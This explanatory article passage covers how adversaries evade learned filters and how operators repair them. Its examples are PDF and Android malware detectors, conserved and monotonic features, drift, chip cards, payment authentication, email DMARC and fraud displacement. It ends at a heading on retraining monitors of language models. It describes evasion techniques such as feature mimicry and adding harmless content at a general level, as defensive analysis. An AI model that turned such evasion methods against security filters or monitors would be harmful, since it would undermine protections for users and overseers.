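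A flat curve can also mean that the model is too simple. Suppose a bank has customers in France and Germany who shop only at home, and thieves use each card only in the other country. The two features, the customer's country and the country of the purchase, together identify every theft. But a model that only adds up a weight for each feature can catch at most half of the thefts without blocking legitimate purchases, however much data it has. A model that can combine the two features catches them all. If filter 2 rose from 38 to 60 per cent with a stronger model, its features would not have been the main problem.

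If the stronger model also stops at 38 per cent, the operator can test how well people do with the same information. Reviewers should first see only what the filter receives, then the complete item and any related records. If they do no better than chance at first but succeed with the full records, the filter probably lacks information it needs. If they succeed with only the filter's inputs, those inputs contain enough information and the model has failed to use it. If reviewers fail with the filter's inputs, that does not prove that every classifier would, because a model can find statistical patterns that people miss.

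Reviewers' uncertainty can also give a rough estimate of the limit. If an item with certain features has a probability q of being harmful, the best possible classifier gets it wrong with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. Averaging this over many items gives the lowest possible error rate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the limit this way, without training any classifier. For example, if seven out of ten reviewers call an item harmful, it contributes 0.3 to the average. The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the reviewers' probabilities. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows an estimate of the lowest possible error that was higher than the actual error of an image-recognition network, so the estimate must have been too high.

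When the features lack the information a classifier needs, the operator can sometimes find it in data already collected. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied programs that AI agents had written to perform tasks unattended, with checks meant to raise an alarm if a change in the programs' surroundings made them fail. With the main AI model tested, the checks missed between 52 and 89 per cent of failures in four of the five kinds of task. Changing the number of failed checks needed to raise an alarm did not make them usable. But the programs' own records contained most of the missing evidence. Adding 32 statistics calculated from those records removed most of the misses, even when the researchers chose the statistics at random. The tests involved no adversary, so they show only that the original checks used too little of the available information.

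The last step is to let an adversary respond to the retrained filter. The operator can simulate the adversary, as Li and colleagues did, or hire people to attack the filter. In either case, the adversary should have the same knowledge and budget as a real attacker, and the operator should keep all the earlier attacks in the training data. In the four-cell example, a single refit after the move to cell C would raise detection from 10 to 40 per cent. If the adversary then imitated harmless items, detection would fall to 6 per cent, and no further refit could raise it above 8 per cent.

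The operator can choose a repair by tracking how much detection recovers after each refit. If detection falls whenever the adversary responds but recovers fully after each refit, the features still work, and the problem is the delay before refitting. If each refit recovers less than the one before, the adversary is approaching the point where no classifier on those features could work. The operator then needs features that the adversary cannot easily change, or new information.

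### How the test can mislead

Wrong labels can make good features look bad. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items labelled as attacks in the test set are harmless messages that users reported by mistake. A perfect filter would block only the other 900, so its measured true positive rate would be 90 per cent. The operator might wrongly blame the features for the missing 10 percentage points.

Unnoticed attacks among the items labelled harmless can distort a test more when the permitted false positive rate is low. Suppose the test set contains 100,000 items labelled harmless, of which 200 are unnoticed attacks, and the operator allows a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or 100 items. A filter that ranks every attack above every harmless item would reach 100 apparent false positives after blocking half of those 200, so its threshold would have to be set so high that it blocked only about half of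 all attacks. Before accepting that a filter has reached its limit, the operator should have someone examine the highest-scoring items labelled harmless.

Wrong labels can also make bad features look good. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that some of the antivirus products that supply researchers' labels flag harmless programs because they are packed. A new filter trained on these labels inherits this error and learns to flag packing too, but it still does well in tests that use the same labels.

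A refitted filter can also look better than it is if the test sample contains only attacks that the old filter caught. Suppose the old filter caught 40 of 100 attacks, and the refitted filter blocks 38 of those 40. Its measured detection rate is 95 per cent, but its true rate could be anything from 38 to 98 per cent, depending on how many of the 60 missed attacks it blocks.

Harmful and harmless examples sometimes differ for reasons unrelated to harm, as they did in file size in the encryption experiment. Aghakhani and colleagues also trained a filter on harmless programs from four packers and malware from the other five. When they swapped the packers, accuracy fell to between 0.01 and 13 per cent, far below chance, because the filter had learned to recognise the packers instead of the malware.

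In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) looked for such accidents in the same collection of programs. They trained a neural network on six mixes of packed and unpacked harmless software, approximated its decisions with a simple decision tree, and examined the most important features by hand. More than 85 per cent of these features reflected packing, file metadata or incidental text rather than malicious behaviour. The important features also changed with the mix of programs.

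An operator can check whether a classifier relies on accidental correlations in its training data by removing the most influential features one group at a time and refitting, as Aghakhani and colleagues did with file size and entropy. If detection drops sharply without one group, the operator should find out whether that group also separates harmful from harmless items collected elsewhere, and how hard it would be for an adversary to change.

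## Choosing features the adversary cannot change cheaply

Training weights each feature by how well it predicts the labels in stored data. That data does not show how hard it would be for an adversary to change the feature, so an operator who wants a lasting repair has to find this out separately.

### Habits and requirements

Many strong predictors reflect habits that attackers could drop without weakening their attacks. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether a PDF file names an author. People who write malicious PDFs may leave the field blank out of laziness, but they can fill it in with almost no effort. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case in Windows malware. Some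 malicious programs create a marker with a fixed name so that they do not infect the same computer twice, and a filter can recognize them by that name until their writers change it.

Attackers keep habits like these only until they have a reason to drop them. A filter that relies heavily on one habit gives them that reason, so the most predictive features are often the first to fail.

A *conserved feature* is one that the adversary cannot change in isolation without breaking the attack. For example, a PDF that attacks by running a script must contain the script and usually something to start it. Tong and colleagues suggest that a link or an attachment could be a conserved feature in spam. An adversary can still remove a conserved feature by rebuilding the attack around a different method, but this takes far more work than filling in a blank field.

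### Finding conserved features by experiment

SL2013, one of the filters that Tong and colleagues studied, examines the internal structure of a PDF, which is a tree of objects such as pages, images and scripts. Each of its 6,087 features records whether a particular path through the tree is present. To find the conserved ones, the researchers took known malicious files and tested which changes broke the attack:

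1. Delete one object and open the altered file in a *sandbox*, an isolated system that records what the file does. If the attack still works, the file did not need that feature.
2. Replace each remaining object with one from a harmless file, and test again.
3. Pool the results. Discard a feature if the files that did not need it outnumber those that did by three to one or more.

Eight features remained, including the paths to scripts and to actions that run when someone opens the file. Another was the list of pages. The attack fails without this list, but it doesn't help distinguish malicious PDFs from harmless ones, which have it too.

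Because the test changes one feature at a time, it can miss some requirements. If a file has two independent ways of starting its script, deleting either one leaves the attack working, and the test counts neither as necessary.

### Hardening four PDF filters

Tong and colleagues then tested whether knowing the conserved features makes retraining work better. They used the iterative retraining of Li and colleagues, in which a simulated adversary attacks each new version of the filter, and compared three adversaries:

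- An *abstract* adversary changes feature values directly and pays a cost for each change. Nothing ensures that the result corresponds to a working file.
- A *real* attack, an automated search called EvadeML, edits actual PDFs. It uses the filter's scores to guide its edits and a sandbox to check that the attack still works.
- A *constrained* abstract adversary works like the first one but cannot touch the conserved features.

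They tested each version by running EvadeML on 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table shows the share of these files that EvadeML failed to get past the filter.

| Filter | Features | Before repair | Retrained on abstract attacks | Retrained on the real attack | Retrained with conserved features held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087, from file structure | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
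| Hidost | 961, from file structure | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | 135, from content, as numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% | Not defined |
| PDFRate-B | The same 135, as yes or no | 100% | 100% | 100% (none needed) | 100% |

With 100 test files, a figure such as 87 per cent is uncertain by about 7 points.

For the two filters that use file structure, abstract attacks were a poor substitute for real ones. An abstract adversary can lower a file's score by switching off the script that does the harm. The retraining loop then adds this description of a harmless file to the training data as a harmful one. After this kind of retraining, Hidost detected noticeably less ordinary malware at false positive rates below 1 per cent. Holding the conserved features fixed rules out such impossible attacks, which made both filters harder to evade and reduced the damage to their ordinary performance.

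The PDFRate results show how much the form of a feature can matter. Replacing each number with a record of whether it was zero raised the share of files that withstood the search from 2 to 100 per cent. The researchers had not expected this improvement. The filter still performed very well on ordinary files.

### A repair that worked against only one attack

Retraining on the real attack looks like the best repair for SL2013 if we judge only by the table. It took ten rounds, and the search began to fail regularly only after the sixth. By the end, though, 96 per cent of the test files could not get past SL2013, and performance on ordinary files had barely changed.

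Tong and colleagues then tried other attacks, including one that can only add harmless features to a malicious file, whereas EvadeML can also delete and swap them. They ran it on the three filters with yes-or-no features. Versions hardened against EvadeML stopped 0 per cent of these attacks in most cases, while versions retrained with conserved features held fixed stopped 100 per cent in every case. The attack changed only the feature values and nobody built the actual files, though adding content to a PDF is usually easy.

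Another attack makes malicious files resemble chosen harmless ones. Most of these files evaded the version of PDFRate-R retrained on EvadeML, but the version retrained on abstract attacks remained robust.

A search finds only some of the possible disguises, and a filter retrained on those can still miss others. Running the same search again will not reveal them. If an operator hires a team to attack a filter, retrains on the results and has the same team test it again, the filter could therefore appear fully recovered even though other attackers can evade it. The final test should use a kind of attack that was not used in retraining.

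### Why conserved features are not enough by themselves

A filter that uses only the conserved features can resist evasion and still do poorly on ordinary malware. Tong and colleagues trained one on SL2013's eight conserved features, and EvadeML never evaded it. But at a false positive rate of 4 per cent, it missed 11 per cent of ordinary malware, while a filter that checked only whether a file contained JavaScript missed 14 per cent. That false positive rate is also too high for an email provider, which would lose customers if it blocked one harmless PDF in 25.

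Eight yes-or-no features allow at most 256 combinations, so many harmless files have exactly the same features as malicious ones. These collisions limit any classifier, and here they occur even before the adversary changes anything. It therefore worked better to bar the simulated adversary from changing the conserved features, while still letting the filter use all the others.

The researchers could not isolate the conserved features with standard statistics. They trained a version of SL2013 with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and increased the penalty until eight features remained. Only three of these were among the eight conserved features, and the filter was easy to evade. To include all eight conserved features, they had to relax the penalty until the filter kept 510 features.

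Features can also fail because of flaws in the software that extracts them. Tong and colleagues built an attack that exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extractor, causing it to miss some conserved features that the files still contained. The filter that used only conserved features caught none of these attacks. PDFRate-R retrained on EvadeML stopped 30 per cent of them, while PDFRate-B retrained with conserved features held fixed stopped 98 per cent, because it could also use its other features.

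Another attack, which inserts harmful code into a harmless PDF, defeated most of the filters hardened against EvadeML and some of those using conserved features. It placed the code on paths that the structure-based filters did not record, since they track only common ones. Tong and colleagues concluded that structure-based filters may be inherently difficult to harden. The remedy in that case is to record more of the file.

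All these results come from a small, old set of files. The researchers trained on about 10,000 PDFs from an archive published in 2013 and tested ordinary performance on a similar number from the same source. They did not measure drift because they had no tests on later files. The ranking of the results is more informative than the exact percentages, which are unlikely to hold on current traffic.

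### Gaming and real change

Statistical selection missed most of the conserved features because it selects features by correlation, while whether a feature is conserved depends on what would happen if someone changed the file. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) describe this difference more generally in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They call a response to a classifier *gaming* if it changes the prediction but not the true label, and *improvement* if it changes both.

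Their example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Suppose skilled engineers contribute more, but contributing does not make anyone more skilled. An applicant who adds contributions to impress the company is then gaming the screen. If contributing does build skill, the same behaviour is improvement. Data on past applicants could look the same in both cases.

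For a classifier f, they measure

improvement = average true label after people respond to f − average true label before

A good feature for a filter is one that an adversary can change most easily by making the item harmless. Let the true label be 1 for a harmless item and 0 for a harmful one. A spammer who adds innocent words to a message doesn't change the average label, because the message is still spam. A malware writer who removes the harmful script from a file raises the average, and the operator has no reason to mind that the file now gets through.

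The definition of gaming also covers people who are not adversaries. A shop that rewords a legitimate newsletter to avoid the spam folder is gaming the filter, since the newsletter was already harmless. Miller and colleagues note that classifiers built to resist all adaptation can be too conservative and burden people.

They also proved that designing a classifier to encourage improvement requires causal knowledge. If a method always found such a classifier whenever one exists, anyone who knew which variables were directly linked could use it to find out which variable in each linked pair was the cause, by solving one design problem per link. Observed data alone generally cannot determine this, so it takes experiments or knowledge of how the system works. The sandbox test is such an experiment because it changes the file and observes whether the harm still occurs.

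However, a feature can be useful without causing the harm. In another of their examples, the classifier uses only a consequence of the true label, and people still improve when changing the cause and the consequence together is easier than faking the consequence alone. In filter design, a symptom of an attack can be a durable feature if hiding it is harder for the adversary than giving up the attack.

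### Classifiers that added content cannot fool

Often an adversary can easily change a feature in one direction but not the other. A malware writer can make a program import functions it never uses, but removing one that it does use may break it. A *monotonic* classifier takes advantage of this. Its score f never falls when a feature increases:

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

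With a monotonic filter, an adversary who can only increase features cannot turn a blocked item into an accepted one. No word can lower the odds of spam, so adding "meeting" to the email in the earlier example would not get it accepted. But the word also could not help a genuine email about refinancing get through, which is why monotonic filters make more mistakes on ordinary traffic.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a robust detector: use any classifier with only features that are hard to modify, or use a monotonic classifier with features the adversary can only increase. For example, an adversary cannot easily remove the readable text in a program, but can reduce the proportion of any one byte by adding others. The paper also proves that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features,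 but finding that processing is difficult.

Incer and colleagues checked which features of an existing Windows malware filter a malware writer could change easily. They kept 8 of its 13 feature categories, some in altered form.

| Feature of a program | What its writer can easily do | How the monotonic filter used it |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries it imports | Add more | Kept |
| Signature from a trusted company | Remove it, but not obtain one | Reversed, so that 1 means no such signature |
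| Which packer produced it | Switch to another packer | Replaced by whether any packer was used |
| Number of files it writes | Raise the number | Replaced by yes-or-no features for reaching 2, 4, 8 and so on |
| Network addresses it contacts | Change them freely | Dropped |

Incer and colleagues had data on 1.1 million programs from 2011 to 2014. In their main comparison, they trained both filters on earlier scans and tested them on later ones. The ordinary filter caught 75 per cent of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9 per cent, and the monotonic one caught 62 per cent at 1.0 per cent. They call the 13-point difference the cost of security. The guarantee covers only the changes they judged easy. Microsoft wrote in a post about such models that an attacker would have to remove malicious features instead of adding clean ones.

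An operator can recover most of the loss by running both filters and blocking whatever either one blocks. One such pair caught 73 per cent of malware at a false positive rate of 1.1 per cent. The monotonic filter alone caught 56 per cent, and no easy change to those programs could get them past it. The adversary's advantage against the pair is therefore at most 17 points, while against the ordinary filter alone it could approach 75.

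In the lag model, if a new evasion cuts the ordinary filter's detection rate to zero until the next update, the filter's average detection rate is 75 per cent × (1 − exposed share). The pair's average is 73 per cent − 17 points × exposed share. The pair does better once the exposed share passes about 3 per cent, so nearly every operator that updates more slowly than the one in the spam example should prefer it.

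Monotonic filters still need retraining. The one trained in March 2013 caught 57 per cent of malware immediately after training and 44 per cent in June 2014, while its false positive rate rose from 1.0 to 4.6 per cent. The ordinary filter's detection rate fell from 68 to 47 per cent over the same period.

Making a classifier more secure can also seem to reduce its performance much less when the data is easy. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that monotonic classifiers were about 99 per cent accurate, with under 2 per cent false positives, on files from the archive that Tong and colleagues used. The comparison between PDFs and Windows programs is rough, but it is another reason to be careful with results from that archive.

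### Newer monotonic filters

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, November 2026) introduces MalSets, an Android malware filter that reduces the drawbacks of making a filter secure. Linear filters and many neural networks start by adding up a contribution from each feature. If a malicious app has contributions of 3 and 0.5, adding two harmless features worth −2 each lowers the total from 3.5 to −0.5. MalSets instead keeps the largest contribution, which stays at 3 however much harmless content the adversary adds. It does this for 200 separate measures of each app and combines the results with weights that cannot be negative.

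MalSets also has no fixed list of features. A text-encoding model turns every feature name into numbers, including names that first appear after training. Covering every feature matters more for a monotonic filter than for others, because if a harmless app contains all the features of a malicious one, a monotonic filter must score it at least as high. Herzog and colleagues found that this constraint affected 32 per cent of malware when the filter used a list of 10,000 features, but 3 per cent when it used every feature.

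They trained on apps from 2021, retrained monthly on 400 newly labelled apps, and measured results from July 2022 to the end of 2024. Their strongest adversary had complete knowledge of the model and added pieces of harmless apps to malware. For the second column of results below, the training data contained no disguised apps. For the last two columns, the disguised apps replaced the originals in the monthly stream, so experts could label some of them.

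| Filter | F1, no attack | Detected malware that then escaped | F1 with retraining on disguised apps | F1 when disguised apps also avoided labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 0.38 | 100% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| MalSets without the monotonic constraint | 0.48 | 97% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| MalSets | 0.38 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Monotonic decision trees | 0.24 | 0% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The constraint lowered the F1 of MalSets by a fifth, and that of decision trees like those of Incer and colleagues by 37 per cent. Retraining the unconstrained version reduced the share of detected malware that escaped once disguised from 97 to about 25 per cent, and brought its F1 almost level with that of MalSets. But this retraining relied on the experts labelling the apps whose classification was least certain. When the adversary kept adding harmless content until the filter classified the malware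 as harmless with high confidence, fewer disguised apps reached the experts, and F1 fell to 0.30.

An operator who reliably gets labels for new attacks may do about as well with an unconstrained filter, and much better in quiet periods. An operator whose labels depend on which inputs the filter classifies as uncertain has a stronger reason to choose a monotonic one. The tests only let the adversary add features, so they do not cover an adversary who removes or hides malicious ones. An adversary can also still poison a monotonic filter.

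### Features that stay stable over time

Dropping the features that change most is a shortcut, because an operator can measure change from stored data without a sandbox or a model of the adversary. Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection*, using 137,500 apps from 2017 to 2022. Android defines some features, such as the functions an app can call, while developers invent others, such as the names of an app's components. In the first three months after the training period, about 60 per cent of the names for one type of component were new, but none of the system functions were.

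Minnei and colleagues then removed the four groups of component names and tested the filter over the next nine quarters. In every quarter, it caught less malware than the filter with all the features, and the share of its alarms that were correct did not noticeably improve. Malware writers often make small changes to existing programs, so an old component name can still identify new malware. An operator who retrains every week may benefit this month from a feature that will be useless in two years.

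Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, separate two properties that this shortcut confuses. Let r be the share of apps that have a feature. The feature is *stable* if r stays close to its value in the training data,

|r(later period) − r(training)| ≤ ε

and *discriminative* if r differs enough between malware and harmless apps,

|r(malware) − r(harmless)| ≥ δ

A feature that every app has is perfectly stable but useless for telling apps apart. *t-robust spaces with dynamic graphs metrics for mitigating concept drift* (Michel and Parrend, 2025) selects features for detecting network attacks by both how little they drift and how much they reveal about attacks.

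Zheng and colleagues found that some features that separate Android malware from harmless apps well keep doing so for years. They trained a neural network on apps from 2014, and the ten features that best separated the two groups that year stayed useful through 2021. The network's F1 kept falling because it also relied on features whose usefulness came and went. Training had produced a poor rule even though adequate features were available. Their method, TIF, splits the training data by date and penalises rules that work differently in different periods. It raised the network's average F1 on 2015 apps from 0.86 to 0.93. An older method, which restricts unstable features in a linear filter, lowered F1 from 0.86 to 0.82 in the same test.

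TIF deals only with drift, and Zheng and colleagues left the problem of adversaries who study the filter to later work. In tests by Herzog and colleagues, TIF's F1 without an attack was 0.40, slightly above that of MalSets. The adversary who knew the model got every malicious app that TIF had detected past it. With monthly retraining on the disguised apps, TIF's F1 was 0.02. A feature may have been stable for years only because no attacker had a reason to change it.

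## Giving the filter new information in payments and email

Most of the features discussed so far come from the item being filtered, such as the contents of a PDF or the functions an app calls. When an adversary can make all of these look harmless, the operator needs information from another source. Banks got it by putting chips in payment cards, and email providers got it by checking which domain a message comes from.

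### Why a chip is harder to copy than a stripe

The magnetic stripe on a payment card stores a fixed string of data, including the card number, the expiry date and a check code. A shop's terminal sends this data to the bank along with the amount, the place and the time. A criminal who hides a reader in the slot of a cash machine can record the string and write it to a blank card, which gives the bank the same data as the real one. A learned filter can still flag unusual spending, but if the criminal shops where and how the cardholder does, the fraudulent payments have the same features as the cardholder's own.

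A chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. For each payment, the chip uses the key to calculate a one-time code called a *cryptogram*:

cryptogram = F(secret key, amount, date, random number from the terminal, payment counter)

The card's issuer can derive the same key, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results, which gives it a signal that retraining on stripe data could never have produced. Someone who records a payment gets a cryptogram that is valid only for that payment. The next payment has a new random number and a higher counter, and nobody can calculate its cryptogram without the key.

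A valid cryptogram proves that the genuine chip took part in the payment, but not who was holding the card, which is why many banks also ask for a PIN. A payment made by typing a card number into a website does not use a cryptogram.

### Counterfeit fraud before and after chips

American banks and shops adopted chip cards late. From October 2015, new rules on who pays for fraud gave shops a reason to accept them. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), a Federal Reserve study, reports figures collected from the card networks for the first year of the change.

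| United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3% | 26% |
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
| All in-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| All card fraud | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.45 | $18.71 |

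Counterfeit fraud fell by 14 per cent, but total card fraud rose by 6 per cent, partly because card spending grew. If each channel had kept its 2015 fraud rate, in-person fraud would have been about $3.79 billion in 2016 and remote fraud about $3.77 billion. In-person fraud was actually $0.88 billion lower than this estimate, and remote fraud was $0.80 billion higher than its own. These differences nearly cancel, so the overall fraud rate hardly changed.

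This doesn't prove that the same criminals moved online. Gerdes and colleagues think that better and more widely available methods of cyber fraud probably contributed too, and they warn against inferring much from two years of data.

Chips could not yet have their full effect in 2016 because about 74 per cent of legitimate in-person spending still did not use one. A bank that allowed 1 per cent false positives could therefore have blocked at most 1.4 per cent of copied-card spending for lacking a chip's cryptogram. Once fewer than 1 per cent of legitimate payments lack a cryptogram, the same bank can block every payment without one.

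British banks adopted chips earlier, and counterfeit fraud there has been falling since 2008. *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, from the banking trade body UK Finance, puts the losses at £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025. It attributes the fall to chips, including their spread abroad, because criminals typically use copied British cards in countries that haven't adopted chip and PIN. Less travel during the pandemic may also have helped, since losses fell from £12.8 million in 2019 to £4.7 million in 2021.

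### Authenticating the customer online

Online payments needed their own new signal. Since 2020, European law has required *strong customer authentication*, which means the customer must give at least two kinds of proof, such as a password, possession of a phone or a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the resulting code is valid only for a particular amount and payee, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it to pay someone else.

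The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and compares payments with and without strong authentication. In 2024, card payments within the area had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication. For payments to recipients outside the area, where the law may not require this check, the rate was three times as high by value.

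The law allows exemptions to keep payments convenient, and 60 per cent of the number of card payments in 2024 went through without the check. Most were contactless payments in shops, where fraud is rare. Banks can also exempt a remote payment if their own risk analysis rates it low-risk. Remote payments exempted this way lost 0.08 to 0.09 per cent of their value to fraud, close to the 0.091 per cent for all remote card payments, although payments that banks had selected as safe should have had a much lower rate. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments likely to qualify for an exemption.

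Among bank transfers, by contrast, fraud is more common in authenticated transfers than in unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to the kinds of transfer that banks exempt, such as those between a customer's own accounts, where a thief has little to gain. A difference in fraud rates between checked and unchecked payments is therefore weak evidence of how much fraud the check prevents.

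### Fraud that passes every check

A one-time passcode sent to a customer's phone proves that whoever enters it has the code. Criminals in Britain now often trick customers into revealing their passcodes, then use them to buy something or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet. UK Finance says passcodes have nonetheless reduced the average loss per case. For remote card fraud, that average fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed (£432 million and £424 million).

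A criminal can also persuade the customer to make the payment. The industry calls this *authorised* fraud, as opposed to *unauthorised* fraud, in which someone else makes the payment. In the EEA, manipulation of the payer accounted for 65 per cent of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024. Stronger authentication can't help, because the customer, the phone and the approval are all genuine, so the bank needs to know whether the payee is honest.

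British banks now check whether the name the customer enters matches the name on the account, which gives them one more piece of information about the payee. This helps when a criminal poses as a customer's solicitor and supplies different account details. Scams of this type, in which the money goes to someone other than the intended payee, made up over half of authorised losses in 2020 and under a quarter (£139 million) in 2025.

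The name check does not help when the customer intends to pay the criminal, as in a fake investment. Losses from these scams rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million. The scams often begin with small payments that look normal. Some victims take years to realise what has happened, so part of the 2025 figure comes from scams that began earlier.

UK Finance reports that 66 per cent of authorised fraud begins online and another 17 per cent through phone networks, so companies other than banks hold much of the missing evidence. In one British scheme, mobile networks send banks real-time signals that may indicate a scam.

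### What email authentication proves

Email was designed to let a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three checks now compare a message with records that the owner of a domain publishes:

| Check | What the receiving server does | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Looks up the sending server in the domain's list of approved servers | The domain in the return address, which readers rarely see, allows that server to send its mail |
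| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Checks a digital signature using the domain's public key | The signing domain takes responsibility for the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | Checks that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The message came through a server or signature authorised by the domain in the "From" line |

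SPF alone does not stop a spammer from imitating a bank. The spammer can use their own domain in the return address, pass SPF, and still put the bank's address in the "From" line. DMARC catches the mismatch and lets the bank ask receiving servers to reject messages that fail.

None of the checks proves that a message is honest. A spammer can pass all three by registering a domain, perhaps the bank's name with an extra word, and publishing the right records for it. Someone who takes over a genuine account can also pass them.

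A pass is still useful because it lets the filter connect messages from the same domain and judge them together. Authentication keeps spammers from forging a reputable domain's address to benefit from its record, so they have to build up a good record of their own or keep buying new domains. The filter can treat a domain with no history as a warning sign. This makes an attack harder, but not impossible.

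### Gmail's rules for bulk senders

Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, published the following year, reported that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received had fallen by 75 per cent. Stricter rules took effect in February 2024 for senders of at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections of mail that breaks the rules.

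Valimail, which sells email authentication, reports Google's results for 2024 in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, 265 billion fewer were sent, and 50 per cent more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same change, the annual total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion.

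These figures count unauthenticated messages rather than spam. The total falls when Gmail turns spam away, but it also falls when a shop starts signing its newsletter or a spammer starts signing spam. The shop's change helps the filter indirectly, because when fewer legitimate messages lack authentication, Gmail can reject unauthenticated mail at a lower false positive rate. But once a spammer signs spam, Gmail can no longer detect it by its missing authentication. To show that the rules reduced spam, Google would need to compare how much of it reached inboxes before and after they took effect.

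The rules also burden honest senders, who have to set up and maintain the records. A forwarded message can fail SPF because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list. A mailing list that adds a footer can break the DKIM signature. If both happen and the domain's owner has asked for strict enforcement, the receiving server may reject a genuine message.

### New information or better training

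Banks were also improving their learned filters during these years, so better training could explain some of the gains. In Britain, banks stopped 61 per cent of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69 per cent in 2025. UK Finance's figures do not separate the effect of learned filters from that of authentication and other defences.

The pattern of losses suggests that chips, rather than better-trained filters, reduced counterfeit card fraud. In the United States, counterfeit fraud fell in 2016 while every other category that Gerdes and colleagues tracked rose, including fraud with lost or stolen cards. Chips would be expected to produce this pattern because they make cards hard to copy but do little against other kinds of fraud. Better training would probably have reduced several kinds at once.

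The evidence for online authentication is weaker. In 2024, the fraud rate on cards issued in the EEA was 17 times as high for payments to recipients outside the area as for domestic payments. The card's issuer can screen both kinds of payment, so better training alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But payments between EEA countries also have more fraud than domestic ones, even though the same law covers both, so some of the gap must have other causes. The EBA and ECB suggest poor cross-border cooperation as one.

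Google's published figures aren't enough to answer the question for email. They show that authentication became more common, but not how much spam got through or how Gmail's learned filter changed over the same period.

### Adding up losses across channels

A bank that measured only counterfeit fraud would call chips a clear success. To judge a repair of this kind, an operator should add up losses in every channel that the same adversaries could use:

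net benefit = Σ (expected losses − actual losses), over all channels, − added cost to honest users

A simple estimate of the losses expected without the repair multiplies each channel's old fraud rate by its new volume of payments. For the United States in 2016, comparing these expected losses with actual losses gives a benefit of $0.88 billion in person and a loss of $0.80 billion online. The net benefit is about $0.08 billion, before subtracting the cost of new cards and terminals. However, this was only the first year, most spending still did not use chips, and some of the remote fraud would probably have happened anyway.

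The total also has to include authorised fraud, in which customers are tricked into making payments. The Federal Reserve's figures leave it out, so a move from stolen cards to scams would look like a fall in fraud. Payment firms quoted by Open Banking (2026), which monitors payments made through apps linked to British bank accounts, say authorised and unauthorised fraud are getting harder to tell apart. UK Finance has published comparable figures for both since 2020.

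| UK losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised fraud | £784m | £730m | £709m | £703m |
| Authorised fraud | £421m | £583m | £460m | £576m |
| Total | £1,205m | £1,314m | £1,168m | £1,280m |

Between 2020 and 2025, unauthorised losses fell by £80 million, authorised losses rose by £156 million, and the total rose by 6 per cent. The apparent displacement depends on the starting year, because both kinds of loss fell slightly between 2021 and 2025. Prices rose by much more than 6 per cent from 2020 to 2025, so total losses fell in real terms over that period. An operator should choose the baseline period before making the repair, because choosing it afterwards can make the same figures look like success or failure.

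Fraud has recently shifted towards scams. In the first half of 2026, UK authorised losses were 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, unauthorised losses were 2 per cent lower, and total losses were 8 per cent higher, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). In the EEA, fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, mostly through bank transfers. The EBA (2025) still considers authentication effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, but says the manipulation of payers will require new defences.

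Displacement can also change who bears the loss. In the EEA, customers bore 38 per cent of losses from card fraud in 2024 and about 85 per cent of losses from fraudulent transfers. At those rates, if €100 of losses moves from cards to transfers, the customers' share rises from €38 to €85. British customers have more protection, because banks must reimburse many victims of authorised fraud. In the rule's first year, banks repaid 88 per cent of the losses it covered.

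An operator who introduces a repair in stages can compare customers who have it with those still waiting. This comparison estimates expected losses better than old fraud rates do, but it overstates the repair's effect if criminals respond by targeting the customers still waiting, because losses in that group then rise. The operator should therefore also check whether total losses across both groups have fallen.

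## Retraining and redesigning the monitors of language models

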